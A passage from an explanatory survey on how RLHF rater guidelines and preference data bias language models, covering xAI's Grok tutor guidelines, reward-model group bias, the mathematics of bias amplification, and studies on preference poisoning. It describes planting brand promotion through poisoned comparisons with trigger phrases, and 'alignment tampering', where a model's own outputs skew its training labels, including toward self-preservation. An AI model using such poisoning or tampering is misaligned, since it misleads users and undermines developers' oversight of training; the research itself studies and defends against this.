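| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

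Displaying a number moved choices by 20 to 27 percentage points, although participants could ignore it. The new question about immediate outcomes moved choices by about 10 points. The question about decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because most people were already choosing that way. Participants did not carry regret over to a second game, possibly because of fatigue, since they found that version harder to concentrate on.

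In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with". They meant this question to favour a third rule, based on how much better the vehicle's prospects were at the end of a path than at the start. The share of choices that fitted this rule was only slightly higher in that group (69.4%) than in the control group (67.8%), but one of their measures showed a statistically significant shift toward regret. A change of wording can therefore shift labels in a direction its designers did not intend.

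Most of these groups were tiny. The statistical tests treat each choice as independent, even though nine people made more than 400 of them, so the results look more certain than they are. The first experiment was larger, but it required the correct scores, which nobody has for ordinary text. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that RLHF for language models mostly compares single answers, where these particular rules largely coincide.

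The experiments show that a designer can change the preferences people express while their goals stay the same. In most cases, the influenced choices led to a learned reward that produced better driving, so this influence isn't necessarily misuse. A comparable test for language models would be easy to set up. One group of raters would choose the better answer about the laptop, and another would choose the answer that gives the user a clearer next step. If the second group chose "buy a new one" more often, the wording of the question would have shifted the labels, even though the guideline didn't mention sales. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect labels and, through them, models.

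### Guidelines that carried an employer's aims

In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described the training document that xAI gave to the raters of its chatbot, Grok. The article draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. xAI told the raters, whom it calls tutors, to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and to apply ten principles, including being unbiased, upholding freedom of speech and not moralising.

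Principles this broad leave a lot to the tutor's judgment, but xAI also gave tutors sample answers with its verdict on each. In one, Grok said that racism against white people is possible, then added that racism is often systemic and that its effects on marginalised groups may differ. xAI marked this as a violation because the "yes" should have stayed "a hard yes". It also marked down an answer that listed the government's measures at the US border without mentioning critics. Examples like these show a new tutor which of two defensible replies the company wants.

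The examples were politically mixed. xAI gave its highest rating to an answer that called the "one-drop rule", an old American test of race, antiquated and simplistic. It also approved an answer that called misgendering hurtful but explained that nuclear war would do far more harm. Four workers still felt the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one thought the tutor training process seemed designed to filter out people with left-leaning views. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to the request for comment. Business Insider did not measure how Grok's answers changed, so its article is good evidence of what xAI asked for but much weaker evidence of what the model learned.

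xAI's aim in this document was political, not commercial. There may have been a business motive behind it, since Otto Kässi, a former Oxford researcher interviewed for the article, saw it as a way for Grok to stand out from other chatbots and thought there was an audience for it. But appealing to customers with a certain political tone is different from telling tutors to prefer answers that sell something, and nothing in the article indicates that xAI did the latter.

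OpenAI has also used rater guidelines to try to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, a trait that training on user approval had probably encouraged. It wants fewer emojis and more restrained language. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises Cox's report, hundreds of contractors read excerpts of real conversations, write down what the user was trying to do and rate several possible replies from one to seven. They also see a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, so they know far more about the context than InstructGPT's raters did.

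Developers can use the same method without human raters. CBS News explains that developers write detailed manuals of their preferred ethical stances, which human reviewers or AI systems then apply to a chatbot's answers. When AI systems do the reviewing, there are no human reviewers who might tell a reporter about the instructions.

None of these published or leaked guidelines includes an instruction to favour an answer because it would earn the company money. In its published instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI instead told raters to consider, in borderline cases, which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. But these documents come from only two companies and, as Lambert notes, contracts with data vendors often forbid publication, so the absence of a known commercial guideline is weak evidence that none exists. Brent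 Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that companies have an incentive to make chatbots "advertiser-friendly", but this remark concerns their motive, not any instruction to raters.

A guideline could also favour sales without mentioning them, for instance by rewarding concrete product suggestions. A reader couldn't tell whether the guideline's writer wanted clearer answers, more purchases or both.

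### Whose views do reward models reflect?

Two papers from 2025 found that reward models fit some groups of people better than others, as we might expect if a company's choice of raters matters. Both papers examined finished open reward models, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the raters and how much from the language model each reward model was built on.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into a distribution of opinion by giving each answer a share proportional to the exponential of its score. For questions with N answers in a natural order, the match with a group of people is

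alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the answer scale that the answers in one distribution would have to move to match the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the final figure is the average score across all the questions.

Overall alignment depended mostly on the reward model. On a second dataset, which used a different distance measure, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 for all respondents together. The order in which groups matched best was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between two models, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle also tried to steer the models toward particular groups by describing those groups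 in the prompt, and found no evidence that this removed the bias.

These results may partly reflect the method. A reward model that gives every answer a similar score will appear evenly divided, so it will match the groups whose own opinions are most divided. Developers also train these models to compare a chatbot's replies, so survey answers are unusual inputs. The ordering is consistent, but it doesn't establish that the models favor the political opinions of the groups they match.

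*Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took comparisons from a public benchmark, removed the programming questions, and translated both prompts and answers using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. The answer labelled "better" in each pair stayed the same. All 17 models picked it less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal higher when asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but scored an answer that gave a PIN higher when the same question was in dialect.

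All 17 models also scored the mainstream version of a text above its machine translation into African American Language. Results were mixed on texts that people had written, with six models favouring the mainstream version, nine favouring the dialect and two showing no significant preference. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from awkward machine translation, although the human-written texts were mostly social media posts, which the models had to score without any prompt. The models were plausibly less accurate on the dialect because developers seldom showed it to raters, as the preference datasets that the researchers checked contained little of it.

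## How does a bias shared by raters pass into the trained model?

Raters' careless mistakes mostly cancel out in training, but tastes that some raters share do not. Training can turn a weak preference held by a few raters into something the model does in most of its answers. The formulas for the reward model and the optimal policy show how large this effect can get and what limits it. The brand examples below use invented numbers.

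### Random errors

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 20% of labels flip at random because raters misread an answer or press the wrong button. A wins if a rater prefers it and the label stays as it was, or if a rater prefers B and the label flips:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

If a share ε of the labels flips at random, an answer's true win rate p becomes an observed win rate of ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). The answer that more raters prefer therefore keeps its lead as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

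Under Bradley-Terry, the difference between two scores is the log of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so the random errors reduce A's lead from 0.85 to 0.49. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes both answers equally often, the optimal policy would favour A by about 4,800 to one without the errors and about 130 to one with them. Random errors make the policy favour an answer less strongly, but they don't change which answer it favours.

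This holds only if the errors are unrelated to what the answers contain or how raters see them. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects people's votes on chatbot answers, and lists noise in individual votes and systematic biases among its limitations. For example, people may favour an answer that arrives quickly. If one model runs on faster servers, that would shift many votes in its favour, and the shifts would not cancel out.

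### A shared preference for a brand

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers to the laptop question, and one answer in each pair names a particular brand. Ten percent of the raters always choose the answer that names the brand, and the rest choose at random. That answer is then chosen 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the time.

If the reward model gives brand answers a bonus of δ, its average loss on these pairs is

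−0.55 · log σ(δ) − 0.45 · log(1 − σ(δ))

This is lowest when σ(δ) = 0.55, so the reward model learns a bonus of δ = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The effect of this bonus on the policy follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. For a given prompt, the policy has to divide a total probability of 1 among the possible answers. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so this quantity is the same for every answer:

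r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Solving for π(y) gives π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), as before.

Now write each answer's reward as its quality, plus δ if it names the brand. Assume that the starting model's brand answers and brand-free answers have the same spread of quality. Adding up the probabilities in each group and dividing one total by the other cancels everything except the bonus:

odds of naming the brand after training = exp(δ/β) × odds before training

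If the brand appears in 10% of the starting model's answers, the odds before training are 1 to 9. The table shows the result for several values of β.

| KL weight β | Factor exp(δ/β) | Answers that name the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 10% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

At β = 0.05, the model names the brand in most of its answers, although nine in ten raters didn't care about it. At β = 1, the starting model's behavior influences the output more than the labels do, and the brand appears in only 12% of answers, even though answers naming it won 55% of comparisons.

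Without a KL penalty, the policy would name the brand every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a majority of just 51% is enough for a policy that maximises reward alone to ignore the other 49%. It also shows that a policy trained with a KL penalty can nearly ignore a minority, even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes the KL penalty as only opposing the pressure towards a single outcome, so developers have to tune it carefully.

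*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured a bias of a similar form in real preference data. The researchers suspected that raters favour familiar-sounding text. They modelled the reward as true quality plus α · log π_ref(y | x), since ordinary phrasing is more probable under a base model. They then took 6,874 pairs of answers from NVIDIA's HelpSteer data in which both answers had the same correctness rating, and compared their helpfulness ratings. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

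This bonus changes the optimal policy by raising π_ref to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, so an answer that was ten times as likely as an equally good alternative becomes a hundred times as likely. We can't calculate the power in practice from the estimates of α, because the researchers measured log-probability per token and fitted it to helpfulness ratings instead of Bradley-Terry scores. Some of the preference for typical text may be deserved, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. The bias might still favour well-known brands because they are more familiar, even if no rater cared about brands, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

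### When the other raters do care

The other 90% of raters can outweigh the bias if they have even a modest preference for the brand-free answer. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time. The brand answer then wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46% of comparisons, which makes δ about −0.16. At β = 0.1, the share of answers that name the brand falls from 10% to about 2%. Training makes the brand less common whenever the other raters choose the brand-free answer more than 55.6% of the time.

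The biased raters still have some effect, since without them the brand would appear in only about 0.2% of answers. But training now moves the policy in the direction most raters want, so a hidden bias survives best where the other raters are indifferent.

An average over all prompts can hide such a bias. Suppose the other raters are indifferent on half the prompts and choose the brand-free answer 60% of the time on the other half. Raters as a whole then choose the answer that names the brand in 50.5% of comparisons, which looks balanced. But if the reward model can distinguish the two groups of prompts, the policy at β = 0.1 names the brand in 45% of answers to the first group and 2% to the second, or about 24% overall.

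*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that ordinary preference learning combines the choices of differing raters by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives on average. Under this rule, a rater who always chooses a brand moves its win rate five times as far from 50% as one who chooses against it 60% of the time. Raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because someone who slightly prefers a brand can gain influence by choosing it every time.

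Lambert notes that raters for early versions of Claude marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but that almost all developers reduce such ratings to one chosen and one rejected answer. This discards the strength of each preference, so one rater's slight liking for a brand counts as much as another's strong objection to it.

That eight-point scale had no option for a tie. Forcing indifferent raters to choose dilutes the bias, because their random choices pull the win rate towards 50%. If raters could declare ties and the developer discarded them, the brand would win every remaining comparison. Random labels on ties also distort the reward model. In simulations from *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), a reward model that allowed for ties estimated the strength of preferences more accurately than a Bradley-Terry model, and its advantage grew as ties became more common.

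### How real training differs

The calculation gives every mention of the brand the same bonus, equal to the log odds in the labels. A real reward model may learn a different bonus. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that this kind of imbalance in the training pairs lets a reward model learn the feature as a shortcut and possibly rely on it too much. The brand bonus could then be larger than the log odds. It could also apply only to certain questions.

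The factor exp(δ/β) also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so β = 0.1 can mean strong optimisation for one developer and weak optimisation for another. Subtracting a group's average score, as Ono and colleagues' algorithm does, doesn't change the optimum because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. But GRPO, from which their algorithm derives, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the answers differ only in whether they name the brand, and 10% do, this division turns a bonus of 0.20 into about 3.3. Other differences between the answers would reduce that figure, so the division strengthens small biases most when the answers would otherwise score similarly.

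Actual training also stops before it reaches the optimum, which would leave the brand's share between the starting rate and the figure in the table. Xiao and colleagues write that, judging by public information, OpenAI appears to use early stopping as one way to limit such exaggeration. They add that it can't fully remove the bias, because the training target is still biased.

The assumption about the comparisons is the least realistic, because few real pairs of answers differ only in a brand name. If brand names mostly appear in detailed answers, the reward model may learn to reward the brand name when raters actually preferred the detail. If both answers in every pair name the brand, or neither does, the labels contain no information about whether raters favor it. But isolating the bias wouldn't take many suitable pairs. With about 400 independent comparisons, a 55% win rate is two standard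 errors above 50%, and OpenAI collected far more comparisons than that for InstructGPT.

### Amplification as a covariance

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general result that doesn't require a constant bonus or equal quality. They apply it to agreement with a user's false belief, but it holds for any behaviour that an observer can score. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. With β as the weight of the KL penalty (they use the letter for the inverse), training to the optimum changes the rate of the behaviour by

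Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's answers, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that answers with the behaviour have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than answers without it. If p is the starting rate of the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among answers with and without it, the change is

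p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

In the brand example with β = 0.1, the brand starts in 10% of answers, so p is 0.1. If m₀ is 1, m₁ is about 7.4 and Z is about 1.64. The change is then 0.35, which raises the brand's share to 45%, as before.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the effect of the bias depends on how often the starting model names the brand. If it never does, the preference training cannot raise the rate, and a starting rate of 0.1% would rise only to about 0.7%. Raters who write demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning can therefore affect the outcome by changing that starting rate, before anyone compares two answers.

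When answer quality varies, a smaller β doesn't always make a bias worse. Suppose every brand answer scores 1, while 5% of brand-free answers score 3 and the rest score 0. At β = 1, training makes the brand more common, because brand answers score higher on average. At β = 0.5, the brand becomes less common, because exp(r/β) gives much more weight to the few answers that score 3. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen, and that the difference in average reward reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

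They also trace that difference back to the labels. It can come only from pairs in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. If Bradley-Terry describes the raters' choices correctly, the difference in average reward equals the average log odds that the answer with the behaviour wins such a pair. In the simple brand example, every such pair has odds of 55 to 45, so the difference is again 0.20.

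But the overall win rate can be misleading if the odds vary. Suppose that, against brand-free answers of equal quality, 90% of brand answers win 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so clumsy that they win only 1% of the time. Brand answers win 54% overall, yet their average reward is slightly lower than that of the brand-free answers, because reward is measured in log odds, which give the rare heavy losses more weight. Training at β = 1 would still make the brand more common, by suppressing the clumsy mentions and favouring the others, so a developer who checked only the average reward would wrongly expect brand mentions to become rarer.

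Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with open reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

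Next, they applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the predicted link between reward and behaviour, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the same reward model measured the difference in scores and selected the answers. The two sets of answers also came from different instructions, so the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging tone as well as agreement. The researchers didn't measure the raters' bias, so the step from labels to reward relies on the proof. Experiments that plant a known preference in the labels can test that step more directly.

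### Why more labels don't remove the bias

More labels reduce random error but don't change the raters' average preference. With 400 comparisons, the brand's measured win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a developer could easily get 52% or 58%, and might miss the bias by chance. With 40,000, the standard error is 0.25 points, and the result will almost certainly be close to the true rate of 55%.

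A better reward model doesn't remove the bias either. Shapira and colleagues prove that it remains even with unlimited labels and a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores. They describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences, not a failure of reward modelling. In their tests, reward models with about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters favoured agreement on a similar share of prompts. Reward models also learn artificial biases readily. In an experiment for *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), researchers altered training pairs so that format or length predicted the preferred answer. When they altered every pair, all the models matched more than 99% of the training labels.

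The gains from extra data in the gold-model experiment therefore don't carry over to biased raters, because the labels there were correct by definition.

Hiring more raters reduces the bias only if a smaller share of the new raters have it. If the developer doubles the number of raters and the newcomers are all indifferent to the brand, the share of biased raters falls from 10% to 5% and the brand wins 52.5% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, the brand appears in 23% of answers instead of 45%. If a tenth of the newcomers also favour the brand, it still appears in 45% of answers.

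Training several reward models and looking for disagreement doesn't expose the bias either. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious reward for cases where the possible scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

μ − σ² / (2β)

This lowers the reward for answers the models disagree on. But if every model has learned the same 0.20 bonus from the same raters, the bonus raises μ without changing σ², so the formula deducts nothing for it.

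## Can preference data make a model promote a brand?

Preference data has made models promote a brand in experiments. Researchers altered a few percent of a preference dataset, and the resulting models praised a chosen company in almost every answer. In later work, a judge with no preference for a brand still produced labels that favoured it, because the better answers happened to promote it. None of these experiments trained a model on the choices of paid raters who liked a brand, so they are only the closest available evidence on whether the invented brand example could happen in practice.

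### Praise for Coca-Cola in almost every answer

Preference poisoning means inserting or altering preference data to plant a behaviour. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an outside attacker, such as a marketing team, that adds its own comparisons to a public dataset. Developers often download such datasets instead of collecting their own comparisons. The researchers tried to make a model mention each of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Shell, either favourably or unfavourably. They did this with two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks.

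To create the poisoned data, the researchers had a language model rewrite good answers to mention the target with the desired attitude, then added comparisons in which these answers won. They added other comparisons to teach the reward model to tell praise from criticism. Together, these came to 4.6% of the data from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset from which the researchers used 44,000 comparisons, and 1% of SHP, which contains 349,000 comparisons based on Reddit votes. The researchers also added the rewritten answers to the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, where they came to 2.3% for HH-RLHF and 5.1% for SHP.

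The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the policy had 11 billion. In each of three rounds, the policy generated 32 answers to every prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned each company favourably after supervised fine-tuning and after the third round.

| Company | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola | 7.9% → 99.9% | 3.2% → 6.1% |
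| Pfizer | 11.6% → 99.9% | 29.8% → 99.5% |
| Shell | 13.9% → 99.9% | 31.1% → 93.4% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of answers, and 18 of the 24 attacks met that standard. Criticism was harder to produce than praise. On HH-RLHF, unfavourable mentions reached only 11.2% for Coca-Cola and 0.6% for Pfizer.

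A developer running the usual checks on the reward model would not have noticed the additions to its training data, because the model correctly predicted about 72% of ordinary held-out comparisons with or without them.

The Coca-Cola attack on SHP failed even though the reward model had learned the bias, choosing the answer praising Coca-Cola over the original preferred answer in 94% of test pairs. The policy seldom wrote such answers, so there were few to select. Every attack succeeded where the fine-tuned model already produced the desired mentions in more than 5.3% of answers. This fits the earlier result that preference training can't amplify something a model never does. But the starting rate doesn't fully explain which attacks succeed, since favourable mentions of refugees on HH-RLHF rose from 3.1% to 99.7%.

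The planted preference was also less specific than an advertiser would want, because the reward model had partly learned to score praise for any soft drink highly. When the researchers replaced Coca-Cola with Pepsi in the test answers for HH-RLHF, the model still scored the Pepsi versions above the original answers 86.4% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the Coca-Cola versions.

The advertising was crude. One rewritten training answer gave advice on preventing wrinkles, then added "just like Coca Cola has been preventing serious thirst for over 130 years!" Early testers would catch a model that did this in every reply. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could limit the mentions to certain prompts, but they didn't try it.

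They found that a reward model trained on clean data was a partial defence, because it picked few of the poisoned policy's promotional answers until most of the available answers were promotional. They therefore recommend taking demonstrations and comparisons from different sources. This would help protect a developer from an outsider, but it would not protect users from a developer that controls both sources.

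### Do larger models resist better?

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They altered 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF by having GPT-4o-mini insert a target, such as Tesla or Starbucks, into the winning answer. They also ended each altered prompt with "What do you think?" so that the model would learn to mention the target only after this trigger. They then trained each model with DPO.

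They measured success as the increase in mentions after the trigger, compared with a model trained on clean data. The table shows this increase in percentage points for three model families.

| Model family | Parameters | Tesla | Starbucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 3.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 77.4 | 72.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 66.5 | 54.4 |
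| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 4.3 | 94.9 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 11.1 | 25.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 1.5 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The two largest Qwen 2.5 models were far more vulnerable than the smallest, while the larger Gemma 2 model was less affected than the smaller one in the Starbucks test. The 9-billion-parameter Yi 1.5 model barely changed for either company. Across all 22 models, the median increase was about 4 points for Tesla and 18 for Starbucks, much smaller than the most striking results. Fu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in each model, and training all the weights might give different figures.

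A low figure also doesn't prove that a model is resistant. With Llama 3 8B, the increase for Tesla was 5.6 points when the trigger was "What do you think?" and 6.7 points when it was "please", but 94 points when it was a phrase that didn't fit the conversation. Everyday wording seems to be a poor trigger, perhaps because it also appears in many unaltered prompts. A topic, such as coffee or cars, would be a more natural trigger for commercial steering, but PoisonBench doesn't test that.

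Fu and colleagues varied the share of altered data from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula to the results. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B, it was

log f = 143.37 · r − 7.41

Here f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the share of altered comparisons. The formula gives an f of 0.06% with no altered data and 4.5% with 3% altered, which is close to the measured share. Each additional percentage point of altered data multiplies f by about 4.2.

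The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of altered data can substantially change a model. But its formula predicts that a dose of 0.1% would increase mentions by only 15%, from about 6 in 10,000 answers to 7. The effect becomes large only at higher doses. The formula is also unreliable for some models. For Qwen 1.5 14B at a dose of 3%, it predicts that about 6% of answers will mention Tesla, but in the main experiment 65% did.

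The mentions were more often positive than negative, although nobody had asked for praise. When Llama 3 8B mentioned Starbucks, a sentiment classifier rated 68% of its answers as positive and 5% as negative. For Tesla, the figures were 46% and 13%. The answers also became less helpful. GPT-4o-mini judged the clean model's answers more helpful than the dataset's preferred answers 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the Tesla model and 49% for the Starbucks model. Each figure is based on only 100 prompts and could be off by about 10 points, but a company that planted advertisements this way would probably lower the quality of its model's answers.

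Fu and colleagues found that altering the supervised fine-tuning data promoted a brand more effectively than altering the comparisons. Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 94.8 points with altered fine-tuning data, compared with 5.6 points with altered comparisons. A company that wanted to influence its model through its raters might therefore have more effect by changing the answers they write than by changing which answers they choose.

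In both poisoning studies, the attacker writes the brand into the answers, whereas raters who only compare answers can only choose between those the model wrote. In the original HH-RLHF data, Tesla appears 56 times in the preferred answers and 53 times in the rejected ones, out of 160,800 comparisons, so even raters who loved Tesla would have had almost no chance to favor it.

### When the brand comes with the better answer

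Preference labels can favour a brand even when raters have no preference for it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that the model in training usually writes the answers that raters compare. If its better answers also tend to mention a brand, answers that mention the brand will win more comparisons, and the reward model may learn to value the mention as well as the quality. They call this alignment tampering because the model influences the data used to align it. The model doesn't need to intend this or know that it is in training.

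They built such a model by training Qwen 2.5 7B to give two kinds of answer, about equally often, to prompts containing the words "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but repeatedly mentioned "AI". The other never used the word and told the user to do something harmful, without any warning. They then collected comparisons in the ordinary way. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a comparison.

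When GPT-4.1 judged pairs of similar answers, it chose the one without the repeated word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41.2% of the comparisons it produced, only the winner contained "AI", while in 0.1% only the loser did. A reward model trained on these comparisons learned the opposite preference to GPT-4.1's, scoring the "AI" version higher in 76.9% of similar pairs.

Training with DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to nearly 100%. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. The answers also got better by GPT-4.1's judgment, so a developer who tracked only quality would have seen an improvement. The PPO runs used a KL weight of just 0.001. At that weight, under the odds formula for the optimal policy, even a tiny bonus for the word makes it nearly certain to appear.

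Hahm and colleagues checked whether people would make similar choices to GPT-4.1. They gave 20 crowd workers 50 prompts each and asked them to pick the best and worst of four answers to each prompt. Of the 993 usable results, 36.1% had "AI" only in the best answer and 1.3% only in the worst. The workers chose the same best answer as GPT-4.1 only 54% of the time, but they favoured "AI" almost as strongly as it did.

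The researchers repeated the procedure, promoting Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike instead of "AI". Only the winning response mentioned the brand in 37% to 39% of comparisons, and only the losing one did in fewer than 0.2%. With best-of-N sampling, mentions of all three brands increased as N rose from 1 to 16. The same happened with six other biases, including sexism and AI self-preservation.

*Alignment Tampering* did not train a policy against the brand reward models. A plain-language summary of the paper on the conference's website goes beyond the experiments by describing trained assistants that became more likely to promote particular brands. The experiments show that selecting among answers increases brand promotion. It is reasonable to infer from the results for "AI" that further training would increase it too, but nobody tested this.

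### Do the labels carry the bias, or do the answers?

Hahm and colleagues varied the set-up to find out what the effect depends on. The table gives the share of answers containing "AI" before and after optimisation.

| Condition | Optimisation | Answers with "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" answers only slightly better | Best-of-16 | 11.0% → 33.2% |
| "AI" answers no better | Best-of-16 | No increase |
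| No trigger phrase needed | Best-of-16 | 45.4% → 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B in place of Qwen 2.5 | Best-of-16 | 24.4% → 78.2% |
| Clean Qwen3 4B, biased labels | PPO | 10.0% → 21.4% |
| Clean Llama 3.2 3B, biased labels | PPO | 11.0% → 15.0% |

The effect depended on a link between "AI" and quality, but a weak link was enough to triple the word's frequency. The effect occurred even without the trigger phrase. It also appeared with prompts from three other public datasets.

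In another test, Hahm and colleagues replaced the reward model with four public ones that had not been trained on the biased labels. These models chose the answer without "AI" in about 70% to 87% of similar pairs. Best-of-N sampling with them still made "AI" more common, because the better answers contained the word. Even perfect raters would not have helped in this case, because the problem was in the answers the language model generated.

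The last two rows of the table address whether biased labels can do harm on their own, which is closer to the worry about raters. The researchers took ordinary models whose better answers did not tend to contain "AI" and trained them against reward models fitted to the biased comparisons. Both models used the word more often afterward, but the increase was much smaller than in the models built to link it with quality. The increase is clearer for Qwen than for Llama, where it was 4 points. If the researchers measured the Llama result on 500 prompts, as in their main experiment, that is just under two standard errors and could be partly chance.

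They also mixed biased comparisons into ordinary HH-RLHF data. When these made up 5% of the data, best-of-N sampling increased the use of "AI" about as much as with the original biased dataset, but the effect did not appear at 3%. The poisoning experiments used doses of a similar order of magnitude. But all the biased comparisons here pointed in the same direction. If 5% of raters favoured a brand, such comparisons would make up less than 5% of the data, because often both answers in a pair, or neither, would name the brand.

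### The remedies and the detector

Hahm and colleagues tested three reward models that other researchers developed to resist reward hacking. InfoRM is designed to discard features of an answer that don't help predict preferences. RRM adds comparisons with answers taken from other prompts, so that irrelevant features appear in both winning and losing answers. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. The table shows the results of training with PPO. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the starting policy.

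| Reward model | Highest share of answers with "AI" | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| WARM | 100% | Over 90% |

InfoRM and RRM limited the bias only by limiting quality as well. With best-of-N sampling, neither they nor WARM prevented the bias from increasing. WARM favoured "AI" in 96.8% of similar pairs, more often than the ordinary reward model did.

Repeated rounds of RLHF, each with new comparisons from the best policy so far, gave a similar trade-off. The use of "AI" still rose quickly in the second and third rounds, but more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then the best policies used the word almost every time, so both answers contained it in 65% of the comparisons. Those comparisons provided no information about whether the word was desirable. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

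This trade-off may be partly due to the experiment's setup. The starting model's good answers contained "AI" and its bad ones mostly didn't, so avoiding the word pushed any method towards bad answers. An ordinary assistant can give good advice about a slow laptop without naming a brand, so removing a brand bias from it should harm its answers less.

The researchers also proposed a way to detect tampering. For one prompt, they drew 512 answers from the model and split them into high-scoring and low-scoring halves. They tested whether the model's internal representations of the answers fell into two separate clusters. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and 2 for a normal one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the method could also help identify the trigger.

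The test was weak at detecting individual prompts with the trigger. Its AUROC was 0.74, which means that a prompt with the trigger looked more suspicious than one without it 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test missed 44% of the prompts with the trigger. Hahm and colleagues report a false positive rate of 56%, but their other figures suggest that this is the share of flagged prompts that were false alarms, or about 28 of the 50. Those false alarms were about 17% of the roughly 160 prompts without the trigger.

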